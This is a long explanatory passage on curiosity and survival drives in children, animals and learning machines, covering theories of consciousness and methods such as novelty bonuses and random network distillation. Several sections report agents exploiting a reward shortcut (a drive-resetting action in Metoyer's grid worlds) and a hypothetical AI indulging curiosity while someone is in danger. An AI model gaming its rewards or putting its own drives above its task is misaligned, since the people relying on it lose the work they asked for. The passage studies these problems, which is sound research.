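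Some evidence suggests that children adjust their exploration to the time available. In two studies of about 80 children each, *Childhood unpredictability and the development of exploration* reports that they chose the more informative option more often in long games than in short ones, although the difference was small and the replication left it uncertain. They also favoured that option in short games, even when it had given smaller rewards so far, which is what a drive would produce. Children who described their childhoods as more unpredictable explored less. This would make sense if exploration depends on how useful knowledge will be, because knowledge loses its value when the world keeps changing, but these children may have differed in many other ways. *Novelty and uncertainty differentially drive exploration across development* reports that children and adolescents tend to explore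 more than adults, and that researchers still do not know why exploration changes with age.

### Would a machine need the drive?

Soares argued in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* (2023) that a machine could get the results of curiosity without the drive. He accepts that an AI needs to learn a great deal about the world to do anything difficult, and that it will probably have to notice when something surprises or confuses it and investigate until it has an explanation. People do this because they are curious, but an AI could do it because it has worked out that the explanation will help with its task, just as it could avoid walking in front of a truck without fearing death. Soares concludes that the usefulness of curious behaviour gives us no reason to expect an AI to value knowledge for its own sake. He suspects that it won't, though he does not claim that an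 AI will have nothing like a human drive.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, went further in a reply on the same page. He argues that a learning system will acquire whatever abilities raise its reward, and that curiosity is one such ability and has no special status. It pays only under certain conditions, and the forager shows why each of them matters:

- The world must be uncertain, but not too uncertain. If the new patch had yielded 8 berries for thousands of generations, evolution could have built in a preference for it. If the yield changed at random every day, one visit would reveal nothing about the next.
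- The agent must be able to use what it learns. Gwern notes that plants are never curious and that plant-eating animals are not very curious either.
- It must live long enough to recover the cost of learning, which for the forager means at least two days.
- It must have a memory, or it will have to try the new patch again every morning.

Gwern then explains why these conditions may not apply to many machines. Each generation of kittens has to learn to pounce through play because nobody can copy what an adult cat has learned into a kitten's brain. Engineers can copy a neural network's weights, the numerical values that hold what it has learned, into every new robot. A robotic cat would then need only a few seconds or minutes to adjust to its own body.

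Robots can also pool their experience. If 100 foraging robots share what they find and the new patch is large enough for all of them, one robot can give up 1 berry to test it, and the fleet gains 150 berries on average for each later day. That robot doesn't have to be curious, because the fleet could pick it at random. Gwern even describes a fleet in which each robot acts on a different theory of the world until it succeeds or is destroyed. The fleet would learn quickly even though each robot behaved like a fanatic. He adds that machines can practise in simulations and learn from records of what people have already tried.

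Pooling changes who has to explore, but some robot still has to try the patch. A large fleet also gains more from each discovery, so it might benefit from exploring more than a single animal would. Gwern's argument is a reason to doubt that each machine needs its own drive, but it does not show that machines can do without exploration.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tested several of these conditions. They trained a language model to choose between three slot machines with different payout rates, and rewarded it only for its winnings. The rates could change after each round. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is always choosing the best machine, the model scored 0.70 when the rates lasted for 30 rounds on average, 0.33 when they lasted for three, and about 0 when they usually lasted for only one. Its score also fell to about 0 when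 the researchers cut its memory to 32 tokens, the small units of text that a language model processes. With a longer memory and stable rates, the model tried the machines somewhat haphazardly at first and then chose more consistently, though it was never rewarded for exploring.

The model explored in this task even when the researchers trained it to maximize reward only in the current round, which surprised them. They suggest that when it had little information, its estimates of the payouts varied almost as if it were sampling from the possibilities, so it tried different machines by accident. In a harder task, where it had to find its way across a grid, it did better when its training also counted reward from later rounds (0.67 against 0.41).

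This supports Soares and Gwern on tasks where information is soon useful. But the model learned from records of randomly chosen actions, which already provided the exploration that might otherwise have required a drive. Random exploration works well with three slot machines. In a large building where the only reward is behind a locked door, an agent that acts at random may never reach it, and its records would contain nothing to learn from.

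### The case for building it in

This difficulty is central to the view of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies what AI would be like if it worked like the brain. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in reinforcement learning, because a machine that has just begun to learn doesn't yet understand the world well enough to recognize when information would be useful. He compares human evolution to a vast search over brain designs and reward functions, and he would expect a similar search for AI to arrive at curiosity too. He doubts that anyone will build AI through such a search, and expects developers to write a curiosity reward by hand because they will find that their systems learn poorly without one.

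Byrnes also thinks that a built-in curiosity drive would make the AI less safe, because the drive can compete with what people care about. He imagines an AI that could rescue him from a burning house but is also curious about how people behave when they are on fire. He would like it to consider every possible way of saving him because it wants him to live, not out of curiosity. People already seek information without being curious about it when they read a very dull book because it will be useful, even though almost anything else would interest them more.

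So Byrnes agrees with Soares that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not need a built-in drive to know, and suggests that developers could switch the drive off at that stage. His example is a chess program, which does not need a built-in urge to protect its queen because it can learn from experience that losing the queen usually loses the game. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, plays very well without such an urge. But every game of chess ends in a result that the program can learn from, while Byrnes's argument for early curiosity matters most where results are rare.

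*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) offers some evidence on both halves of his view. Metoyer searched for useful drives in small grid worlds containing keys, doors and boxes. Each candidate reward combined four needs, which the agent could relieve by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or opening or closing a door or box. He used two tasks for the search, then tested the best reward on a third, in which the agent had to find a key in a side room and unlock a door. He published his planned tests before the search began, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

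| Reward, in addition to the task reward | Average success during training | Runs that mastered the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0 of 20 |
| Bonus for novelty | 6% | 0 of 20 |
| Drives found by the search | 46% | 4 of 20 |
| Drives designed by hand | 77% | 20 of 20 |

The agents clearly needed more than the task reward. A simple drive for novelty helped very little here, although it helped more on one of the easier tasks. The best results came from drives into which Metoyer had built information about which key and door mattered. This supports the claim that a learner starting from nothing needs extra rewards when success is rare, but gives less support to the claim that those rewards must come from curiosity. These are also toy worlds, and a different learning method might have done better without the extra rewards.

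Metoyer then trained new agents with the searched drives on one of the original tasks. In half of the runs, he gave them an action that reset all four needs at once and rewarded them as if they had satisfied those needs. Average success fell from 83% to 14%, below the 29% that other agents had reached with the task reward alone. By the end of training, agents used the reset less often than random play would have, but they still acted indecisively. The reset probably removed the guidance that the drives had provided, since a key is no longer worth picking up when the need for it is at zero.

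The search had taken place in worlds with no reset action, so it could not have selected against drives open to this shortcut. The same may be true of drives that evolution selected in surroundings very different from our own. The experiment shows that a drive that helps an agent learn can also distract it from its task. It does not test the danger Byrnes describes, in which the agent remains capable and satisfies its curiosity in ways that harm someone.

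### After the drive is switched off

If developers switch off a curiosity reward partway through training, as Byrnes suggests, the cleaning robot no longer gets a reward for opening cupboards. Opening them takes time away from cleaning, so the habit should fade. But a habit that doesn't reduce its reward for cleaning may survive, since further training won't discourage it.

Singh and colleagues describe a related case, the "shaping rewards" that engineers sometimes add to speed up learning without changing the best policy for the task. Their influence disappears as the agent learns more, because they act like initial guesses that experience gradually overwrites. Animals' intrinsic rewards last because the brain keeps supplying them. This suggests that a curiosity bonus would have less lasting effect if developers removed it early and followed it with plenty of other training than if they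 kept it to the end.

Skills can be more durable. *Intrinsic motivations and open-ended learning* (2019) describes simulated robots that learned skills in a "childhood phase" using intrinsic rewards. A simulated evolutionary process selected those rewards according to how well the skills later served on other tasks. This is close to what Byrnes has in mind, but a robot could do well on the later tasks without still having any tendency to explore for its own sake.

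People can keep a drive even when it no longer serves the purpose it evolved for. A commenter on Soares's post says he knows why evolution made him afraid of death, but he still would not be content to die if he had a million children. People can likewise understand what curiosity is for and go on valuing knowledge that will never help them reproduce. However, their brains still reward discovery, so they are a poor guide to how an AI would behave after its developers removed that reward. To find out whether the AI would still value knowledge for its own sake, developers would have to remove the reward, continue the training, and then offer the AI useless information that it could get only by doing slightly worse at its task.

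### Learning from what people already know

Machines can also skip the early stages of learning by training on human text, which records the results of an enormous amount of exploration, including the mistakes. A machine can read that a mushroom is poisonous without anyone having to taste it again. Gwern points out that people may have explored so much, and recorded so much of it, that an AI has less need to explore for itself. He cites GPT-4, the leading language model when he wrote, as a system that did very well without any built-in drives.

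Language models are strong evidence that a mind can acquire broad knowledge without being curious, because they acquire theirs in pretraining without seeking anything out. They also weaken Byrnes's argument where it would otherwise be strongest. He thinks a machine needs a drive until it can recognise when information would be useful, but a model that has read thousands of accounts of people planning, experimenting and looking things up may be able to do so before its reinforcement learning begins. His argument remains more convincing for machines that learn from their own experience alone.

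Rentschler and Roberts's experiment used Llama 3.2, which had already learned from a large body of text before it was given the slot-machine task. That earlier training may partly explain why the model explored well, but the experiment cannot show how much it contributed. Repeating the experiment with an untrained network would help to measure this.

Many things that a machine may need to know are also missing from text, such as which patch has berries this morning or how an untested drug affects the liver. The machine then has to look or experiment, and it can decide whether to do so by estimating the value of the information, as the forager did. A problem is harder to handle when every attempt fails, because reinforcement learning has no successes to build on. A bonus for trying something new might help, but developers can also start with easier versions of the problem or have the model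 make many varied attempts at once.

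## Do curiosity and survival drives give rise to intelligence and self-awareness?

Some scientists think that drives do more than make an animal eat or explore. In their view, an animal comes to be aware of itself because it has to look after its body, or because it is trying to understand the world. "Self-awareness" has at least three meanings here:

- Having a self-model can be as simple as what the cleaning robot does when it predicts that its battery will run out before it finishes the kitchen.
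- Knowing what one does not know is a kind of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking. A student does this when she skips an exam question because she can tell that she has forgotten the answer.
- Conscious experience of oneself is what a thirsty person has when she feels thirsty. There is something it is like to be her at that moment.

Self-awareness can mean predicting one's own internal state, having feelings, or recognizing gaps in one's knowledge, and an agent may have one of these without the others. A robot may predict its battery charge perfectly and feel nothing, and a newborn baby may feel hungry without recognizing that there are things it does not know. Intelligence is distinct from all three, since an agent might solve many kinds of problem without being self-aware in any of these ways.

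### Feelings and the body

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that consciousness began with feelings about the state of the body. Singer and Damasio (2025), in *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness*, set out a recent version of his theory. It would explain a walker's thirst on a hot day as follows:

1. Her body loses water and moves away from the balance that keeps her alive.
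2. Her nerves and blood carry signals of this change to her brain.
3. Her brain represents the condition of her body, and she feels thirsty.
4. Because she feels thirsty, she looks for water.

Singer and Damasio argue that feelings could not guide behaviour in this way if the organism were unaware of them. *Sensing, feeling and consciousness* adds that a person also learns from such a feeling that she exists and how well she is doing. The theory therefore claims to explain conscious experience of oneself. Singer and Damasio think that perception of the outside world, reasoning and language came later in evolution.

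Singer and Damasio also propose a mechanism. Most of the nerve fibres that carry signals from inside the body have little or no myelin, the fatty coating that insulates faster nerves. Chemicals in the surrounding tissue can affect these fibres along their length, so their signals can vary by degrees instead of just switching on and off. Singer and Damasio believe that this close mixing of nerve and body produces feelings, although they acknowledge that few studies have identified the chemicals involved. The mechanism could explain how the brain tracks the body so closely, but it is less clear why tracking the body should feel like anything.

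The neuropsychologist Mark Solms tries to explain why we feel some needs and not others. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (2019), he points out that the body regulates its blood pressure without any feeling, and he does not believe that thermostats are conscious. He thinks feeling becomes useful when an animal has several needs at once and faces a situation its reflexes cannot handle.

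Solms's theory is about conscious experience, but it also gives feeling a part in intelligence, since feeling helps animals to choose and learn in unfamiliar situations. Suppose a hiker lost in fog is thirsty, tired and cold. On this theory, her midbrain ranks these needs according to her circumstances, and she feels the one that matters most. If that is the cold, getting colder feels bad and getting warmer feels good, so she can try walking on or sheltering behind a wall, judge each by how it makes her feel, and remember the result. If she suddenly struggles to breathe, she will stop noticing the cold. Solms calls consciousness "felt uncertainty" because a need feels worse as she becomes less certain of meeting it.

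Solms's main evidence comes from children born without a cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He quotes the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who spent a week with five families of such children, aged ten months to five years. The children smiled, laughed and cried, and they preferred particular toys and tunes. Some kicked hanging trinkets to make noise. By contrast, a small injury to the core of the brainstem can put a person into a coma. Solms concludes that the upper brainstem generates consciousness and that feeling is its most basic form.

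The children's behaviour makes it plausible that they feel something, though they cannot confirm it in words. The comas are weaker evidence, because consciousness could depend on the brainstem without arising there. Solms replies that people report strong emotions when doctors stimulate these deep regions electrically. But those people also have a cortex, which may contribute to what they feel.

Solms accepts that something without consciousness could conceivably rank its needs in the same way, but he replies that animals could conceivably move around without legs, and that doesn't mean they don't use legs. This is a fair defence of a theory about animals, but it doesn't help anyone apply the theory to machines. A robot could rank charging, cooling and cleaning by comparing three numbers, and we would have no reason to think it felt any of those needs.

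### The self as a prediction

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks the brain cannot directly observe the causes of its sensory signals, so it keeps predicting the signals and correcting its predictions. *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain* (Seth and Friston, 2016) applies this idea to signals from inside the body.

The brain can remove a prediction error by changing either the prediction or the thing it is predicting. Suppose it predicts a body temperature of 37°C and the temperature falls to 36°C. Changing the prediction to 36°C would remove the error but leave the person cold. If the brain keeps the prediction, the error can set off shivering, which brings the temperature back up. Predictions about the body therefore serve mainly to control it.

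In Seth's theory, these predictions also make up our emotions and part of our experience of being a self. On this view, emotions feel good or bad because the predictions serve to keep the body in good condition, whereas the things we see have shapes and positions. The theory gives a clear reason for an animal to have a self-model, because an animal can regulate its body more easily if it can predict what it will do. Seth also uses the theory to explain what experiencing oneself is like, which is harder to test. Seth and Friston acknowledged in 2016 that researchers had not yet found direct evidence that the brain predicts the body's internal signals in this way.

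Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, suggests that only living things can be conscious. He thinks consciousness may depend on the way living cells constantly rebuild themselves, which computers do not do. Simulating a brain on a computer might then fail to produce experience, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. A commenter in the forum discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* objects that a simulated calculator really does add numbers. Seth agrees that simulating a computation is enough to carry it out. Neither example shows whether consciousness is more like addition, which a simulation can carry out, or more like rain, which it cannot produce.

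In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If they aren't, a machine could have them without being alive. Seth distinguishes the claim that consciousness requires life from the weaker claim that we can understand human experience only by remembering that we are living things. His arguments about bodily regulation support the weaker claim better.

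### The urge to seek

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp counted curiosity among the brain's basic emotions. He described a SEEKING system that makes animals explore and forage. As Solms summarises it, needs such as hunger and thirst can activate this system, but the urge to seek has no particular object at first. Animals are born expecting that whatever they need is somewhere in the world, and learning then directs them toward particular things, such as a bush with berries. On this view, curiosity and survival use much of the same brain machinery. Panksepp considered SEEKING a feeling, so his theory is about conscious experience, though not specifically experience of oneself.

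Kesner and colleagues separate the search for information from bodily needs more sharply. A hungry rat looks for food until it has eaten, while its interest in something new soon fades. But exploration may never stop completely. When experimenters put rats in the same small chamber for half an hour a day, the rats explored less over the first several days but still explored at the start of every session. Their interest returned after just a few hours away.

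Kesner and colleagues trace this behaviour partly to the supramammillary region, at the back of the hypothalamus. They propose that its signals to the hippocampus help an animal learn about its surroundings, and that a separate route to the dopamine neurons makes the animal explore more vigorously. They define reward by its effect on behaviour, without referring to conscious experience, which is sensible because we cannot tell from a rat's sniffing whether it feels eager.

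### Representing oneself to save space

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposes in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2009) that curiosity could lead an agent to form a model of itself. His agent stores everything it has observed and done, and looks for regularities that let it store the same history in less space. Because the agent itself is involved in all of that history, it can save space by creating an internal code that stands for itself.

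Suppose the cleaning robot has a camera, its own bumper appears in every picture, and describing the bumper takes 500 bits. Describing it separately in each of 10,000 stored pictures takes 5 million bits. Storing one description and noting that it applies to every picture takes little more than 500. The robot can save more space by learning that the whole scene shifts to the right whenever it turns left.

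This is a good argument that an efficient learner will represent itself, but a scratch on the camera lens would also appear in every picture and get its own code. To tell its bumper from the scratch, the robot has to learn which parts of its experience depend on what it does. It could learn this from a history it had not chosen. Curiosity, which engineers can build in by rewarding an agent for improving its compression, might give the robot a more varied history to learn from, but the self-model comes from the compression. Schmidhuber suggests that an agent actively using a code for itself could be called self-aware or even conscious. The argument supports self-awareness in the sense of having a self-model, but it gives no reason to think the agent experiences anything.

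### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of active inference combines survival and curiosity. It comes from his free-energy principle, which holds that living things must avoid surprising states to stay alive. "Surprise" means how improbable something is according to the agent's own model, which includes the conditions the agent needs to survive, so being on dry land is very surprising for a fish. The agent can calculate free energy, which is never lower than its surprise, so keeping free energy low keeps surprise low too.

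To choose between plans, the agent compares their expected free energy and prefers the plan with the lowest. In words,

expected free energy = −(expected information gain) − (expected preference for the outcomes)

and in symbols,

G(π) = −E[D(q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π))] − E[ln p(o)]

Here π is a plan, s is a state of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, and o is what it would observe. The agent's beliefs are q, and D measures how much an observation would change them. The probability p(o) represents the agent's preferences and is higher for outcomes it wants more. E is the average over everything the agent might observe if it followed the plan.

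Suppose a deer can drink from a familiar stream or visit a new valley that has a 50% chance of having water. If the deer is mildly thirsty, we might set p(o) at 0.7 for drinking and 0.3 for going without; if it is very thirsty, at 0.95 and 0.05. The deer learns nothing from going to the stream. If it visits the valley, it finds out whether there is water there, which is an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.69.

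| Plan | Expected free energy when mildly thirsty | Expected free energy when very thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar stream | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| New valley | 0.09 | 0.83 |

The deer chooses the option with the lower number, so it explores when it is mildly thirsty and goes to the stream when it is desperate. It would make the same choices on the last day of its life, whereas the forager who cared only about berries explored only when she had time to use what she found. Information gain works like a curiosity drive because the formula gives the deer credit even for information it will never use.

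Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, describe an earlier version in which agents value having a variety of possible outcomes, especially when they like those outcomes about equally. This could explain why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. Schwartenbeck and colleagues also argue that an agent that plans in this way must represent itself performing particular actions in the future, and so must have a model with a "sense of agency". Planning does require a self-model, but it can be a very simple one. A chess program represents the positions its own moves would lead to, but few people would call it self-aware.

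### The dark room

A common objection to Friston's principle is that an animal trying to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-energy minimization and the dark-room problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

Friston replies that surprise depends on what the agent expects. The signals in a dark room hardly change, but an animal whose model includes food, light and company would find it very surprising to go without them, so it would leave as soon as it could. Animals that evolved to live in caves would not find a dark room surprising. The deer example leads to the same conclusion. If the deer sits in a cave where it knows there is no water, it learns nothing and goes thirsty, so its expected free energy is 1.20 when it is mildly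 thirsty and 3.00 when it is very thirsty. Both are much worse than going to the stream.

Thornton is concerned that the principle then becomes true by definition. If a theorist may give an animal any expectations, the principle fits both an animal that explores and one that hides. Friston accepts the circularity and compares it to natural selection, where the fit survive and we call them fit because they survive. He says "Dark-Room agents can only exist if they can exist". Clark agrees with much of Friston's answer but worries that the principle is compatible with so many ways of living that it may explain little about the human mind in particular.

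Friston's reply answers the original objection. The theory does not predict that people will hide in dark rooms, because it builds a need for food and a varied life into what the agent expects. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* similarly says that expected free energy solves the problem because humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark. We still need evolution, development and learning to explain why humans have these expectations. Active inference is better seen as a description of how drives combine than as an explanation of where they come from.

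### Knowing that one does not know

In Loewenstein's theory, people must notice a gap in their knowledge to become curious, which seems to involve knowing that they don't know something. Philosophers disagree about whether curiosity depends on this awareness.

Peter Carruthers argues in *Basic Questions* (2018) that curiosity is a simple questioning attitude directed at the world. A cat that hears scratching behind a cupboard wonders, in effect, what is making the noise. It need not think "I don't know what is making the noise", which would require a concept of knowledge. If Carruthers is right, a creature can be curious without any awareness of its own mind.

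Louise Goupil and Joëlle Proust disagree in *Curiosity as a metacognitive feeling* (2023), arguing that an animal becomes curious after monitoring how much it needs information and how likely it is to get some by exploring. This monitoring can happen automatically and without concepts, so babies and animals can do it. *Metacognitive Feelings* similarly distinguishes feelings that arise automatically, such as having a word on the tip of one's tongue, from deliberate judgements about one's own thinking.

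Goupil had worked on *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know* (2016), an experiment with 20-month-old infants. The infants watched someone hide a toy and later had to point to where it was. Those who could turn to a parent for help tended to do so when they were more likely to point to the wrong place. This suggests they could tell when their memory was poor. Someone who agrees with Carruthers could reply that a weak memory fails to prompt the infant to point, and the infant then looks to its parent without noticing anything about its own mind.

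The evidence from adults is clearer. *Piquing Curiosity* describes experiments in which participants saw new scenes or heard new songs, some of which shared features with ones from earlier in the experiment. Participants were more curious about those that shared features, and most curious when they reported déjà vu or its equivalent for sound. They were also more inclined to use limited resources to find out more. A person with déjà vu feels that a memory is close but can't retrieve it, so the feeling seems to be about their own memory. These results are good evidence that metacognitive feelings can contribute to curiosity in adults, but they don't show that all curiosity depends on such feelings.

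Carruthers agrees with Goupil and Proust that a creature can be curious without having the thought "I am ignorant". They disagree about whether it needs an internal signal of its own uncertainty. The best evidence for such a signal comes from adults and toddlers, so Carruthers may still be right that simpler animals can be curious without one.

### An agent that predicts its own mistakes

Engineers can build in a signal of this kind. In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) put a simulated agent in a 10-by-10-metre room with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. The agent had no assigned task. It could move around, look through a camera, and push or twist any visible object within 2 metres.

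The agent had two neural networks. In the most successful version, the first was a world model that took a series of images and predicted which action had produced the change between them. The second, which Haber and colleagues call a self-model, predicted how large the world model's errors would be over the next several steps for each action the agent might take. The agent favoured actions for which the predicted errors were large.

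At first the agent mostly moved itself around, and its prediction errors fell as it learned how its movements changed what it saw. It then turned to the objects, which were harder to predict, and its errors rose again. By the end it had an object within reach and in view 61.1% of the time, compared with 0.40% for an agent that acted at random. With two objects and a self-model that looked 40 steps ahead, the agent learned to gather the objects and play with both.

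The curious agent also learned more. It correctly identified the forces it had used on an object 51.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the random agent. Haber and colleagues then tested how well the agents' visual processing could distinguish the 16 shapes, and accuracy was 28.5% for the curious agent and 12.3% for the random one. In another version, the agent still sought out errors but could not improve the visual layers of its world model. It played with objects often (47.9% of the time) but identified the forces correctly only 33.1% of the time, so the agent also needed a network that could learn from the experience curiosity gave it.

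Calling this agent "self-aware" is misleading. Its self-model predicts another network's errors and contains nothing about the agent's past or what the agent is. It is a self-model only in a very narrow sense, a crude form of knowing what one does not know. Even that knowledge is incomplete, because the agent cannot tell which mistakes it could learn to avoid. For example, if it presses an object straight into the floor, the object stays still however hard it presses, so the agent can never learn to infer the force from the images. Nothing in the experiment suggests conscious experience. Haber and colleagues also designed the self-model and used it to produce the curiosity, so the experiment does not show a curiosity drive giving rise to self-awareness.

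### Ability without bodily needs

Language models are the strongest counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires drives. They gained much of their ability by predicting text, with no body to keep alive, and can now write computer programs, translate between languages, and solve mathematical problems that most people can't. Later reinforcement learning builds on abilities they already have, and its rewards, such as one for writing a working program, have little in common with a drive like hunger.

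The success of language models counts against the strong claim that an agent has to feel its needs to cope with unfamiliar problems. Solms may be right that animals solve such problems by feeling, but there seem to be other ways to solve them. This does not refute Damasio, Solms or Seth on conscious experience. Seth argues that intelligence is about what a system can do, so a good enough simulation of intelligent behaviour may count as intelligence. He thinks a language model contains only an impoverished imitation of how people process language, but he doesn't conclude that it lacks intelligence. He treats experience separately because a system could behave intelligently and feel nothing.

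Someone who thinks intelligence depends on drives could reply that language models learn from text that people wrote because of their drives. People wrote cookery books because they and others were hungry, and medical books because they wanted to stay alive. Many scientists wrote about their discoveries because they were curious. A model can learn from these books without having the drives that led people to write them. Perhaps intelligence could never have arisen without drives, even if engineers can now pass it on to a system that has none.

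It is plausible that curiosity and survival drives first gave rise to intelligence, but this gives developers little reason to build drives into a new model, since they can already train it on human writing. AlphaZero is partial evidence against even the historical claim, because it learned without human games. But it learned only board games, and it was trained to win them. A better test would be to train a model on recordings of the natural world that contained no human writing or speech, and see whether it became good at a wide range of tasks.

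The inheritance also makes it hard to judge whether language models are self-aware. Their training text is full of people describing their thirst, their doubts and their sense of being someone, so a model could learn to write such descriptions without having any of these experiences. Reichert, in *Is biology necessary for consciousness*, points out that language models can now act as the "brain" of a robot. The robot may need a self-model to move its arms accurately, but having a body does not by itself give it anything like thirst, since its battery can run flat without this mattering to the language model.

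## How is curiosity programmed into a learning machine?

Engineers usually program curiosity with the formula from the first section:

total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward

Most research in this field concerns how to calculate the intrinsic reward. Developers train the agent on the sum of intrinsic and extrinsic reward but usually measure its performance by extrinsic reward alone, such as points scored in a video game.

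If β is too small, the agent may never find anything to learn from. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a maze of nine rooms, with its goal in the room furthest from the start. The agent never reached the goal without a curiosity bonus, but usually learned to reach it every time with one.

If β, the weight on intrinsic reward, is too large, the agent neglects its task. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) uses a room of 15 by 15 squares, empty except for one coin. The coin is worth 1 point, and picking it up ends the episode (one round of play), which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. Suppose each newly visited square gives an intrinsic reward of 1. With β at 0.001, wandering for the whole episode earns at most 0.2 points, so the agent should go straight to the coin. With β at 0.1, wandering can earn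 almost 20 points, so the agent does better to avoid the coin.

The best β also depends on the size of the intrinsic reward, which varies between games and changes as the agent learns. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies, each with its own β and γ (the number that makes distant rewards count for less), and a separate program keeps choosing among them based on their recent scores. In some games this program mostly chose exploratory policies at first and less exploratory ones later.

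### Rewarding the unfamiliar

The simplest intrinsic reward depends on how often the agent has been in a situation before:

intrinsic reward = 1/√n(s)

Here n(s) is the number of times the agent has visited the state s. The agent's bonus is 1 on its first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. Counting visits works well in a small grid world. But two camera images are almost never identical, so a robot that counted images would treat nearly everything as new. Engineers address this with "pseudo-counts", which estimate how familiar an image is from its similarity to earlier ones.

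Another approach is to reward prediction error. A world model that predicts every pixel would be a poor basis for this, because the agent could stare forever at leaves moving in the wind. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, designed a method that ignores such details:

1. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features. It learns which features to use by trying to work out, from the images before and after an action, which action the agent took. Moving leaves don't help with this, so the features tend to leave them out.
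2. A world model takes the current features and the agent's next action, and predicts the next features.
3. The agent acts, and the program compares the prediction with the result:

   intrinsic reward = (η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

4. The world model learns from its error, so the same event earns less next time.

The double bars stand for the distance between the two lists, and η scales the reward. If the model predicts the features (1, 3) and the actual features are (2, 5), the squared distance is 1 + 4 = 5. With η at 0.2, the agent receives a reward of 0.5.

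Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a maze from the game Doom by filling 40% of the agent's view with random noise. The agent still learned to find its goal every time, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, introduced a reward that does not require predicting the future. It uses two networks. The first, f, has random weights that never change, and it turns each image x into a list of numbers. The second, g, sees the same image and learns to predict what the first will produce. The reward is the second network's error:

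intrinsic reward = ‖g(x) − f(x)‖²

The first network's numbers are arbitrary, but the second network predicts them well only for images similar to those it has trained on. A large error is therefore a sign that the image is unfamiliar. The method also takes little compute.

### The noisy-TV problem

Wrong predictions are a good reason for an agent to keep exploring only if the cause is too few examples. Predictions can also be wrong because the outcome is random, the agent's model is too simple, or training has failed.

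Suppose an agent looks four times at a blank wall, a puzzle and a screen showing random noise. Its prediction errors might be as follows:

| | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 | Visit 4 | Summed error | Total fall in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Puzzle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Random noise | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets the most reward from random noise, although it learns nothing from it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because such an agent could watch television static forever. The standard remedy is to reward learning progress instead, so that the agent gets the most reward from a puzzle it is learning to solve and none from noise.

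In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues put a television in the maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently. The features that Pathak and colleagues designed did not prevent this, probably because the agent's own actions changed the picture on the screen.

The same thing can happen without a television. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent rewarded for prediction error kept moving back and forth between two rooms. The researchers had set the game to repeat the agent's previous action at random moments, so near the boundary the agent could not reliably predict which room it would be in next.

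Random network distillation avoids this trap because the right answer for any image is always the same. Once the agent has seen both rooms many times, it gets little reward from either. But a stream of random images may be a problem if each one looks unfamiliar. In *Never Give Up*, Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) built a maze to test this, with walls that changed colour at random on every step.

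### Rewarding what the agent learns

To measure learning progress, the program can compare the world model before and after an update:

intrinsic reward = L(old model) − L(updated model)

L is the model's prediction error on a recent stretch of experience, and the models before and after an update must be tested on the same stretch. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026), a research proposal that does not yet report experiments, defines this error as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to what the agent observed. If an update raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.5, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. For a fair coin, a good model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5 before and after the update, so the reward is zero.

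The Economist's *A sense of curiosity is helpful for artificial intelligence* (2018) compares this to giving the agent a boredom threshold, because the agent moves on once its errors stop falling.

Schmidhuber's compression progress applies the same idea to everything the agent has stored:

intrinsic reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

The cleaning robot from the previous section would earn almost 5 million bits of reward for discovering that its bumper appears in every picture, but it would earn that reward only once. Random noise has no shorter description, so the robot earns nothing for observing it. Compression and prediction are closely related, because an event that the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store, so raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 saves one bit.

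Information gain measures how far an observation changes the agent's beliefs:

intrinsic reward = D(beliefs after ‖ beliefs before)

D is the same measure as in active inference, but here the beliefs are about how the world works. Suppose the agent has a coin that is equally likely to be fair or two-headed. If the first toss lands tails, the agent's belief that the coin is fair rises from 0.5 to 1, a gain of ln 2. Later tosses produce no gain, even though the agent still cannot predict them.

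To calculate information gain, the program:

1. records the agent's beliefs before an action;
2. updates them on the result;
3. pays the agent for the difference.

An exact calculation is impractical for a large neural network. The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an approximation that uses several networks and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Networks with different starting weights tend to make different predictions about a puzzle they have had little training on. With enough training on random noise, they should all predict the same average, and the reward fades.

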